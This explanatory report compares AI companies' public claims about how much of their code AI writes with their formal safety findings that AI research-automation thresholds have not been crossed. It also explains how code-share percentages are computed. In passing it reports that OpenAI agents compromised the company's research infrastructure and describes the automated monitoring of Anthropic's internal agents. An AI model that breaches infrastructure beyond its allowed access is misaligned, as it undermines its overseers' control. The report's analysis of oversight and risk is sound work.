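# Company claims that AI writes most of their code, and formal findings that AI research thresholds are not crossed

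## What are the two kinds of statement, and why do they seem to conflict?

Companies that build large AI models now use those models to help build the next ones, and they make two kinds of public statement about this. In essays, interviews and posts, they give figures for how much of the company's code AI wrote or how many times faster staff work. In safety documents, they judge whether a model has become able to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, using a threshold the company set itself. Through most of 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported high and rising figures but concluded in its safety documents that its models had not crossed the threshold.

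For example, in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that, as of May, Claude had authored more than 80% of the code the company merged. The figure covers only code accepted into the company's shared codebase, not the scripts and experiments that staff run once and throw away. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool Claude Code.

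Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24. The model's *System Card* (2026) concludes that Opus 5 does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research and development, for two reasons. Staff had used the model heavily in their daily work, and it did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic also did not see a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI.

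Someone new to the subject could reasonably suspect that one of these statements is wrong, because an AI that writes four-fifths of the code at an AI company would seem close to doing the company's research. Anthropic based the July finding partly on internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work, and the system card refers readers to the June essay for some of those measures. A lack of communication between departments therefore can't explain the mismatch.

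Anthropic reached the same conclusion on September 22 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, it declared the threshold met based on models it expects to build, while still judging its newest released model to be below it.

### What the work consists of

AI research and development is all the work of making better AI models. Favaro and Clark divide it into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing model training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. Much of this work is unglamorous. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, a news article from September 2025, describes researchers adjusting settings, running thousands of tests, comparing outputs and looking for ways to get more out of the same hardware.

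Tasks at Anthropic vary in how much they leave the employee to decide. A newcomer might be asked to fix a broken export button. With more experience, the same person gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and chooses the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Any of these tasks may produce code, but the percentage of lines written by AI doesn't show who chose the problem or who decided that a result was trustworthy. Favaro and Clark say that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing goals.

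### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic issued its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. According to Transformer, OpenAI already warned in the 2023 edition of an AI system that improves itself and so gets better at improving itself.

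Anthropic describes its framework as voluntary and revises it often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, sixteen days before the Opus 5 system card. Among other changes, it revised the research threshold, which is the level at which the company will treat its models as automating or dramatically accelerating AI research and development. A formal finding is the company's written conclusion on whether a model has reached this threshold.

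Formal findings appear in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a particular model and gives its test results. The Opus 5 card has more than 190 pages, about six of them on AI research. A risk report comes out every three to six months and covers the company's models together, including some it uses only internally. In it, the developer makes a case for how large the risks are and whether the benefits justify them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend) as a chain of eight numbered claims.

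Anthropic writes all of these itself. For a risk report, its own specialists assess the risk and draft the text. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate.

### Automation and acceleration

Under Anthropic's policy, either of two developments is enough to cross the threshold. The first is automation, where models could replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost. The second is acceleration, where people still take part in the research but the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to AI itself.

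AI can speed up a company's research a good deal while automating very little of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its results on November 5, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic had made about two years of progress, by historical standards, in one year. Human researchers were still in control, and most of the gain came from them using AI as an assistant.

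Conversely, AI can take over one step of the work almost completely while the whole process speeds up much less, because the remaining steps hold it back. Favaro and Clark report that human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code.

Readers found Anthropic's policy ambiguous about whether the threshold referred to faster researchers or faster progress. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold refers to a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Doubling each researcher's output would not by itself be enough.

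Full automation of AI research would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Favaro and Clark say that Anthropic has not reached this point and that it is not inevitable. The main worry is speed. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, whose work Transformer describes, imagines an AI system that does research as well as a top human scientist. A company could run thousands or millions of copies of it, whereas today perhaps a few dozen people drive the biggest advances. Progress might then outpace safety checks and regulation, leaving less time to prepare for all other risks from AI.

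Acceleration alone raises a milder form of the same concern. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each new model arrives sooner and does more of the work on the next, which leaves less time to verify that the model is safe before it starts that work. This is probably the best reason for a threshold that can be crossed before AI makes every researcher unnecessary.

### What follows from declaring a crossing

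It matters which side of the threshold a model falls on because Anthropic has attached plans to it. The company says it will complete ambitious research projects on security and keep central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems will search for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. It also plans to test systematically whether its models' behaviour matches its intentions. It says it will report publicly on all this, subject to review by at least one outside party.

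Anthropic has also promised to delay development and deployment if it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Whether a model has crossed the threshold also affects outside scrutiny. The policy requires a full external review of a risk report when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. If Anthropic finds that no model has crossed, this requirement does not apply, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can still ask for a review, and Anthropic can invite one, as it did with METR.

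Governments have an interest too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act to company frameworks of this kind. A legislature could also adopt a company's threshold and attach reporting duties or restrictions to it. Wrongly finding that the threshold had not been crossed would then delay protections that people were counting on, while wrongly finding that it had would burden a company, and perhaps its customers, because of a danger that had not arrived.

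### Who decides

At present, developers judge their own models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the public has learned about the technology and its risks mainly from the companies, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. METR had unusually deep access but could only comment. Anthropic made the decision and had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published.

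Anthropic acknowledges that deciding whether a model has crossed a research threshold involves judgement. In February 2026, it found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

Whether a threshold has been met can depend heavily on judgement, as Anthropic's November declaration shows. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the wording through successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. In an amended version, the company warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In a further amendment on November 10, it announced that it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and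 its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in its current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, and had called this assessment uncertain.

As Zinner says, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows the company to count a threshold as crossed based on what it expects, so the question "has the threshold been crossed?" can have two correct answers at the same company in the same week, one for a model and one for the company.

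Suppose a certifier, such as a regulator, an auditor or a standards body, had to decide whether to declare that a threshold had been crossed, and others would act on that declaration. Anthropic's policy recommends a similar role for third parties, who would eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. A certifier looking at the company in late July 2026 would have had both the 80% figure and the Opus 5 finding to consider, each published by Anthropic itself.

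### Three ways to read the conflict

One possibility is that the public claims are inflated. A count of merged lines can rise because AI writes more lines than the job needs, or writes code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Favaro and Clark also report that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and they say that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. If inflation fully explains the apparent conflict, better measurement should shrink the claims until they are consistent with the findings.

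The findings may also be too lenient. A company that sets the threshold, holds the data and faces the consequences of crossing the threshold has some room to lean towards "not yet." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. July 15 was nine days before the Opus 5 system card.

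Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read METR's report and Anthropic's policy, and it looked to her as though the acceleration part of the threshold had already been crossed, according to a comment that Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not been crossed in July. These people have seen far more than the public has, and they disagree about a close call, but none of them describes a company hiding an obvious crossing.

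The remaining possibility is that both statements are roughly right because they measure different things. The code share measures how much of one output, code, AI produced. The threshold concerns whether AI could do all of the work or has doubled its overall pace. The share could then rise to 100% without the company crossing the threshold, if people still chose the problems and the overall pace did not double. A company could also cross the threshold in a year when its code share hardly changed, because its AI systems had become better at choosing experiments.

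These readings are compatible. The 80% figure could be somewhat too high and the July finding somewhat too lenient, and a gap could still remain after correcting both, because writing code is only part of AI research.

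## What have company leaders said about AI-written code, and what do the percentages count?

Between October 2024 and November 2026, technology companies and their executives put the share of code written by AI at anywhere from a quarter to 100%. Much of that range reflects improvements in the tools, but the percentages also measure different things. An executive may mean all the code a company merged in a month or only the code he wrote himself last week, and the best-known figure was a prediction.

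### Forecasts and personal accounts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted at a conference in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. His remarks, as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*, don't specify whose code he meant.

The 100% figures mostly come from people describing their own work. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posted on X that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months and that he no longer made even small edits by hand. He had submitted 22 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) in one day and 27 the day before. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon also said he had stopped writing code.

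Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic was AI-generated. An Anthropic spokesperson gave a lower company-wide figure of between 70% and 90%, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026). AI wrote about 90% of the code for Claude Code, a lower share than for Cherny's own code.

Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic's Labs team, told an audience at the Cisco AI Summit on February 3 that Claude wrote effectively 100% of the code "for most products at Anthropic." His figure excludes some products and may also exclude the code Anthropic uses to train and test models, which matters more for a research threshold. The Indian Express' report on the talk, *‘Claude writing Claude’*, omitted the "most products" qualifier from its headline, which said that AI generates nearly 100% of Anthropic's code.

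The 80% figure from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is the hardest to interpret. He gave it at an event run by the investment firm Sequoia Capital in spring 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*, which relies on a Business Insider report, treats the number as a statement about OpenAI's own code. But JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* quotes him as saying that coding agents, which carry out a whole programming task instead of suggesting the next line, went from writing 20% of "your code" to 80% during December.

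Brockman's phrase "your code" seems to describe a developer's experience with the tools rather than a count of the code OpenAI merged. He also said it was hard to know what percentage AI was *not* writing, which suggests he was estimating. His 80% and Anthropic's 80% are therefore probably different kinds of figures.

### Figures for whole companies

Google has published figures for longer than most. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, first gave one on an earnings call in October 2024 (McKenna, 2024). Computer Weekly quotes him as saying that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at Google, and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, puts the share at around 30% in 2025. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, gave 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn.

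Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, reached 65% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

Anthropic updated its figure in October 2026, reporting in its prospectus that Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The Russian technology company Yandex reported a figure of 90% for November, but it counted new lines of code that its engineers created with AI's help, according to Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*.

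| Date | Speaker and occasion | Claim | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sundar Pichai, earnings call | "more than a quarter" | New code at Google | Computer Weekly |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, conference | "90% of the code" in three to six months | Not specified; a forecast | ITPro |
| April 2025 | Satya Nadella, public remarks | About 30% | Code at Microsoft | Nolan |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, post on X | "100%" | His own code | Nolan |
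| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70% to 90% | Code across Anthropic | Nolan |
| February 2026 | Mike Krieger, Cisco AI Summit | "effectively 100%" | Most Anthropic products | ITPro |
| April 2026 | Sundar Pichai, company blog | 75%, up from 50% in autumn 2025 | New code at Google, approved by engineers | Pichai |
| Spring 2026 | Greg Brockman, Sequoia event | From 20% to 80% in December | "your code" | JBizNews |
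| June 2026 | Anthropic, essay | More than 80% in May | Lines merged to production | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | Anthropic, prospectus | More than 90% in September | "Contributions" to the codebase | Infobae |
| November 2026 | Yandex, statement to the press | 90% | New lines created with AI's help | Sostav |

### How the 2025 forecast fared

Amodei's deadline for AI to write 90% of code passed in September 2025. If he meant software in general, he was wrong. Google, which builds its own models and has strong reason to use them, was at 50% that autumn. He was more cautious in forecasting that AI "may" be writing essentially all code by March 2026, but Google was only at 75% that April.

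If he meant Anthropic, his prediction was much closer. The latest date he gave was September 2025. The spokesperson's range of 70% to 90% came about four months later, and the company reported more than 90% for September 2026. Neither figure covers September 2025, so Anthropic may have met the prediction on time or late, depending on how strictly the code is counted.

Krieger treated the forecast as a success, telling the Cisco audience that Amodei had predicted 90% and that the figure was now effectively 100%. That is a success only if the prediction was about Anthropic's products, and Amodei's phrase about being "in a world where AI is writing essentially all of the code" is hard to read so narrowly. The forecast was too early for the industry, but it seems to have matched what happened at Anthropic within a year or so, which many people doubted at the time.

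### What goes into the fraction

An AI-written code share is the amount of code attributed to AI divided by the total. To calculate it, a company has to choose a unit, which code to include in the total, and a rule for who counts as the author.

The share of code written by AI can be measured in characters, lines, or whole changes such as commits and pull requests. A line count gives more weight to large changes, while a count of pull requests weights them all equally. This matters because AI can produce very large changes. Krieger said that people on his team regularly send each other pull requests of 2,000 to 3,000 lines. If Claude writes one 2,000-line request and people write nine one-line requests, Claude has written more than 99% of the lines but only 10% of the requests.

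The total can include all code written at the company or only merged code. It may also include files that ordinary software, rather than a person or AI model, generates automatically from other files. It can cover either the code added in a given period or the whole codebase, much of which may be years old.

News reports often blur the distinction between a share of new code and a share of the whole codebase. Basu reports in *Inside IPO-bound Anthropic* that Claude contributed 90% of the company's codebase in September, but the figure in the prospectus is a share of that month's contributions. Reports of Nadella's remark are similarly unclear. Nolan writes that AI is generating about 30% of Microsoft's code, while ITPro reports that 30% of the company's code was AI-generated, which readers could take to include decades of old Windows code.

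Authorship is the least settled of the three. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei quoted engineering leads at Anthropic who said they let Claude Opus do the work and then edited it. Suppose Claude writes 100 lines and an engineer rewrites 20 of them. A company would report 80% if it counted only the lines kept from Claude's draft, or 100% if it credited the whole change to whoever produced the first draft.

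Some companies use vaguer wording, which makes it harder to tell what their percentages count. In a post about how its staff use AI, Google wrote that AI "helps generate" 30% of new code, and Yandex's figure also covers code written with AI's help. Either description might include a line that an engineer typed after asking a chatbot for advice.

Human approval doesn't show who wrote the code either. Google's engineers approve the AI-generated code counted in its 75% figure, and Brockman said that OpenAI makes sure a human is responsible for all merged code, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026). A person can be responsible for a change without having written, or even closely read, every line.

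### Google's own definition

*AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reports that AI completed 50% of characters at Google in June 2024 through code completion, a feature that suggests how to continue the code at the cursor. This percentage is the number of characters developers accepted from AI suggestions, divided by the sum of those characters and the ones they typed by hand. It excludes copied and pasted characters.

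Four months later, Pichai told investors that the share was just over a quarter. It's unlikely that Google's engineers had halved their use of AI in the meantime. A later paper by Google engineers suggests a better explanation. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, added pasted text to the total, except for full-file pastes and those of 1,000 characters or more. They published the result for four weeks in March 2025 both ways:

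- with pasted text in the total, AI wrote 28.7% of the code;
- without it, AI wrote 70.6%.

Both percentages describe the same developers using the same tool in the same month. Together they imply that, of every 100 characters the developers entered, they accepted about 29 from AI, typed about 12 and pasted about 59. AI therefore "wrote most of the code" only if pasted text is excluded.

Pichai's early figures, a little over 25% in October 2024 and around 30% in 2025, are close to the count that includes pasted text. He may have used that formula or a similar one, but he didn't say so on the earnings call.

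The formula credits AI when the developer accepts a suggestion, so a developer who accepts 50 characters, deletes them and types 50 others has produced a 50% AI share with no AI text left in the file. Pasting code from a chatbot lowers the AI share. The share can also rise without any improvement in the model. It rose by 41% in relative terms when Tabachnyk and colleagues made suggestions appear sooner by changing how the editor stored and reused them.

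The formula also describes a person working in an editor who accepts or rejects a few words or lines at a time. It doesn't obviously cover an agent that writes whole files by itself. In April 2026, Pichai wrote that Google was moving to "truly agentic workflows," so Google probably calculated the 75% another way. His post doesn't explain the method, so the jump from around 30% to 75% could reflect a change in definition as well as in how Google's engineers work.

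Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that by October 2026 Pichai no longer considered the percentage meaningful because, in his view, AI now influenced nearly every line of code that Google shipped. He preferred to cite how many changes engineers submit and how many of them Google later has to reverse.

### Why Anthropic has reported both 80% and 90%

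Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code. The figure in the June essay is lower, at more than 80%, and Anthropic explains in a footnote that the leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

The footnote gives two reasons why the lower figure is conservative. The system that attributes lines to Claude has gaps, so some of Claude's lines are counted in the other 20%. That 20% also includes automatically generated code and other material that people didn't write by hand.

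A made-up example shows how much these choices can change the result. Suppose a company merges 1,000 lines of code in one week, of which AI wrote 800, ordinary software generated 100 and people wrote 100. Throwaway scripts add another 1,500 lines, of which AI wrote 1,450.

| What the company counts | AI-written lines | Total lines | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All merged lines | 800 | 1,000 | 80% |
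| Merged lines without the machine-generated files | 800 | 900 | 89% |
| Merged lines and scripts | 2,250 | 2,500 | 90% |
| Merged lines and scripts, without the machine-generated files | 2,250 | 2,400 | 94% |

Anyone at this company could quote any of these rows without exaggerating. Counting pull requests would widen the range of percentages further. If AI's 800 merged lines arrived in 8 pull requests and the 100 handwritten lines in 12 small ones, AI would have written 40% of the pull requests.

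The footnote's explanation is plausible, and the example shows that scripts alone could account for the gap. But Anthropic didn't publish a count of its scripts, so outsiders can't check whether they explain it. It's also unclear how the spokesperson arrived at 70% to 90% in January, or whether that range included scripts.

According to Infobae, the prospectus doesn't define the "contribution" used in its figure, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also omits how much of the generated code reaches production without human changes. Anthropic warns in the filing that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them. The rise from more than 80% in May to more than 90% in September may be real, but part of it could come from a change in what Anthropic counts.

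Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports another figure from the filing: in the three months to September 30, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. As a rough check, if Claude wrote exactly 90% of that code, each engineer would still be writing more than 4.5 times as much per day as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all the code. That is unlikely, because engineers now spend more of their time directing Claude and reviewing its work.

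More likely, Claude's share of the lines is well above 90%, or the remainder is mostly machine-generated files and lines that Anthropic failed to attribute. If each engineer still typed as much as in 2024, code they didn't type would make up about 98% of the total. Or "contributions" may not mean lines, in which case the two numbers can't be combined like this. In any case, how much code people at Anthropic still write can't be worked out from the 90% figure.

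### Measurements from outside the companies

Researchers outside these companies have found much lower shares, though for different code. A study published in the journal *Science* in January 2026 examined code written in the programming language Python on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. According to Nolan, it found that AI had written about 29% of the functions, which are short blocks of code that each do one job, in the United States and a smaller share in other countries.

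The 29% estimate is useful because the researchers weren't selling a coding tool and because it covers many programmers instead of one company's staff. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, since public Python code on GitHub includes work by hobbyists, students and companies that adopted AI late, while Anthropic's engineers have early access to its models. The paper also appeared in January, so it had to use older code, and Google's reported share rose from 50% to 75% in about half a year. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how far Anthropic was ahead of ordinary programmers than of whether it exaggerated.

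A larger study, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), analysed companies' internal records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including coding activity on GitHub. As of March 2026, 95% of the firms had adopted coding agents, but the agents accounted for only 10.8% of pull requests, according to UA.News' *AI zwiększyła ilość kodu, lecz nie wydań oprogramowania*. This figure may miss code that developers generated with an agent and submitted under their own names. A 3,000-line change also counts the same as a one-line fix, so the agents' share of lines could be much higher.

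Surveys give results in between. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). JetBrains, which makes programming tools, ran a survey between May and July 2026, according to Gulf News' *90% of developers surveyed now use AI coding agents at work*. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) gives the JetBrains survey's result as 47%.

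Survey respondents estimate from memory, and few developers record who wrote each line. Sonar's category also includes code that people wrote with substantial help from AI, which would raise its figure. Even so, both surveys' figures are far below the 75% to 90% that Google and Anthropic reported in 2026. No one has measured the share for the whole industry, but the AI companies' figures are almost certainly not typical.

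## What have companies said about AI speeding up their research?

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both made claims about AI's role in parts of AI research other than writing code. OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had an "automated research intern." On September 17, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Senior people at both companies also published essays that month warning about how fast AI was improving.

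*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions involved in these claims: how much of the work AI does, and how this affects the pace of AI progress and people's ability to oversee it. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly published answers to the first question.

### OpenAI's research intern

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set targets in October 2025, predicting an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. By March 2026, OpenAI had made a fully automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years, as Heaven reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026).

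OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the post announcing that the company had met the first deadline, defines a research intern as a system that completes "well-defined research tasks" while people direct it. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a well-defined task, someone has already decided that the question is worth asking and what would count as an answer. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

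The automated researcher planned for March 2028 would also work under human supervision. Its job would be to advance deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, and alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. Heaven reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described the goal as "a whole research lab in a data center."

### What OpenAI measured

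OpenAI says it reached the intern goal "according to our measurements," but it doesn't name a test the system had to pass. It reports several kinds of evidence, some much more informative about research than others.

The simplest measure is usage. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour.

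As eWeek points out, this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Four agents that each run for six hours add up to three workdays, even if the researcher discards all their work.

OpenAI also counted experiments per active experimenter, and the number was higher in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI warns that its computing power had also grown significantly, so the agents may not account for the whole increase.

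OpenAI ran a record number of experiments in August, while it was holding back work on its newest models. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it put new restrictions on training and paused some of it for two weeks. It added more restrictions on August 7, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. The number of experiments is therefore a poor guide to how fast the newest models were improving.

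To find out what researchers used agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' output with a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The scheme divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every category grew between January and August. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure, but agents later did much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

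That last result fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but the amount of text is a crude measure of planning. An agent might write 3,000 lines of code to run an experiment and one sentence recommending the next experiment, and that sentence could matter more.

Some of the most persuasive evidence is anecdotal. OpenAI's researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where those questions moved. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. This is a small piece of evidence, but it suggests that researchers were getting help from somewhere other than their colleagues.

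### How often the agents needed help

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the latest six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would probably take a person four to eight hours.

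The definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days, while eight hours is one working day. OpenAI gives no comparable intervention rate for longer tasks, but says that agents need more steering as complexity rises. People probably intervene in an even larger share of the multi-day tasks that agents complete.

The success rates also exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is a sensible way to measure success, but it probably removes many of the tasks most like research, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

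The announcement could still be true, since the definition allows for human direction and human interns need help too. OpenAI's claim is modest under that definition, but a reader who sees only the word "researcher" in the 2028 target could easily mistake it for a bigger claim.

OpenAI gives no figure for how much faster its research has become. It says the measurements fit the impression of many staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress." However, it expects the overall pace to rise less than the individual metrics because the steps that are hardest to automate are bottlenecks.

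### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's figure comes from a prototype it calls the R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research and development work on a scale of automation levels (AL) that Epoch AI designed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it without human involvement.

Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the two levels that matter most here. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads" and can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level prompt, while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL5 would notice a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

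| Level | AI's part in the work | Share of Anthropic's measured work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | None, or less than collaboration | Less than 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large chunks, under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, under human supervision | 26% |
| AL5 | All of it, with no human involved | None |

Anthropic reported the 26% and said more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. The shares in the first two rows follow from those figures.

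Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the result the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The result is clear evidence that Claude does more of the work, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% of work that Claude drives had taken up 26% of the staff's time, and Claude now did it instantly while everything else took as long as before, research and development would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because supervising Claude takes time.

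### Where the 26% and the 1% come from

Mint reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including messages on Slack (a workplace chat service) and other documents. It used its own models to do the rating. By this index, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. Anthropic introduced the index in September, so it presumably calculated the February figure from old records.

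Claude's role clearly grew a lot in six months, but the jump from under 1% to 26% can make the change in ability look larger than it was. Suppose Claude could do 45% of one kind of task in February and 55% in August. If "most of a task" means more than half, this modest improvement would move every task of that kind from AL3 to AL4. More than 64% of the work was at AL3 in August, so the share that Claude leads could soon rise steeply again for the same reason.

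Written records may also make the higher rating more likely. If two researchers settle on an approach over lunch and one of them then types a short request to Claude, the record contains a high-level prompt followed by a lot of work from Claude. A model reading that record could easily conclude that Claude led the work. There may also be errors in the other direction, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell which are more common without seeing the records.

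Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged some of these problems, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI. Anthropic also stressed that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area measured, so the index doesn't show that Claude could build its own successor. The company planned to keep publishing the measurements and to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics, according to Raj.

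The same release gives some figures on human supervision at this scale. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. Automated monitoring covered more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. About 50 of the highest-priority cases a week went to a person. Engineers also oversee the tasks they assign, but they can't be following most of the agents' decisions individually.

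Anthropic also published figures related to Chan and colleagues' concern that automation might speed up capabilities more than safety. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work, or about 12% counting only AI-driven research. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

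### What Pachocki and Amodei wrote

Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, on the same day as OpenAI's measurements. Both discuss recursive self-improvement, and Willison (2026) suggested on his blog that this was OpenAI's "new AGI." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Pachocki argued that accelerating progress was creating new dangers. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

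On September 12, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and, according to Ghaffary, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown.

OpenAI wrote in another September post, which Business Today quotes, that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

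The two companies probably disagree more about what the term means than about the facts. Amodei was describing the beginning of a process in which AI does a growing part of the work on the next AI. OpenAI was denying that the process had reached the point where no people are involved. Anthropic's index supports both statements, since Claude led a quarter of the work in August but did none of it fully autonomously.

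A reader who sees only Amodei's sentence could still get a very different picture from one who sees only OpenAI's. Five days after publishing the index, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cross its research threshold. Amodei was also arguing for a slowdown, and that argument is more convincing if the acceleration has already begun.

### Is progress itself getting faster?

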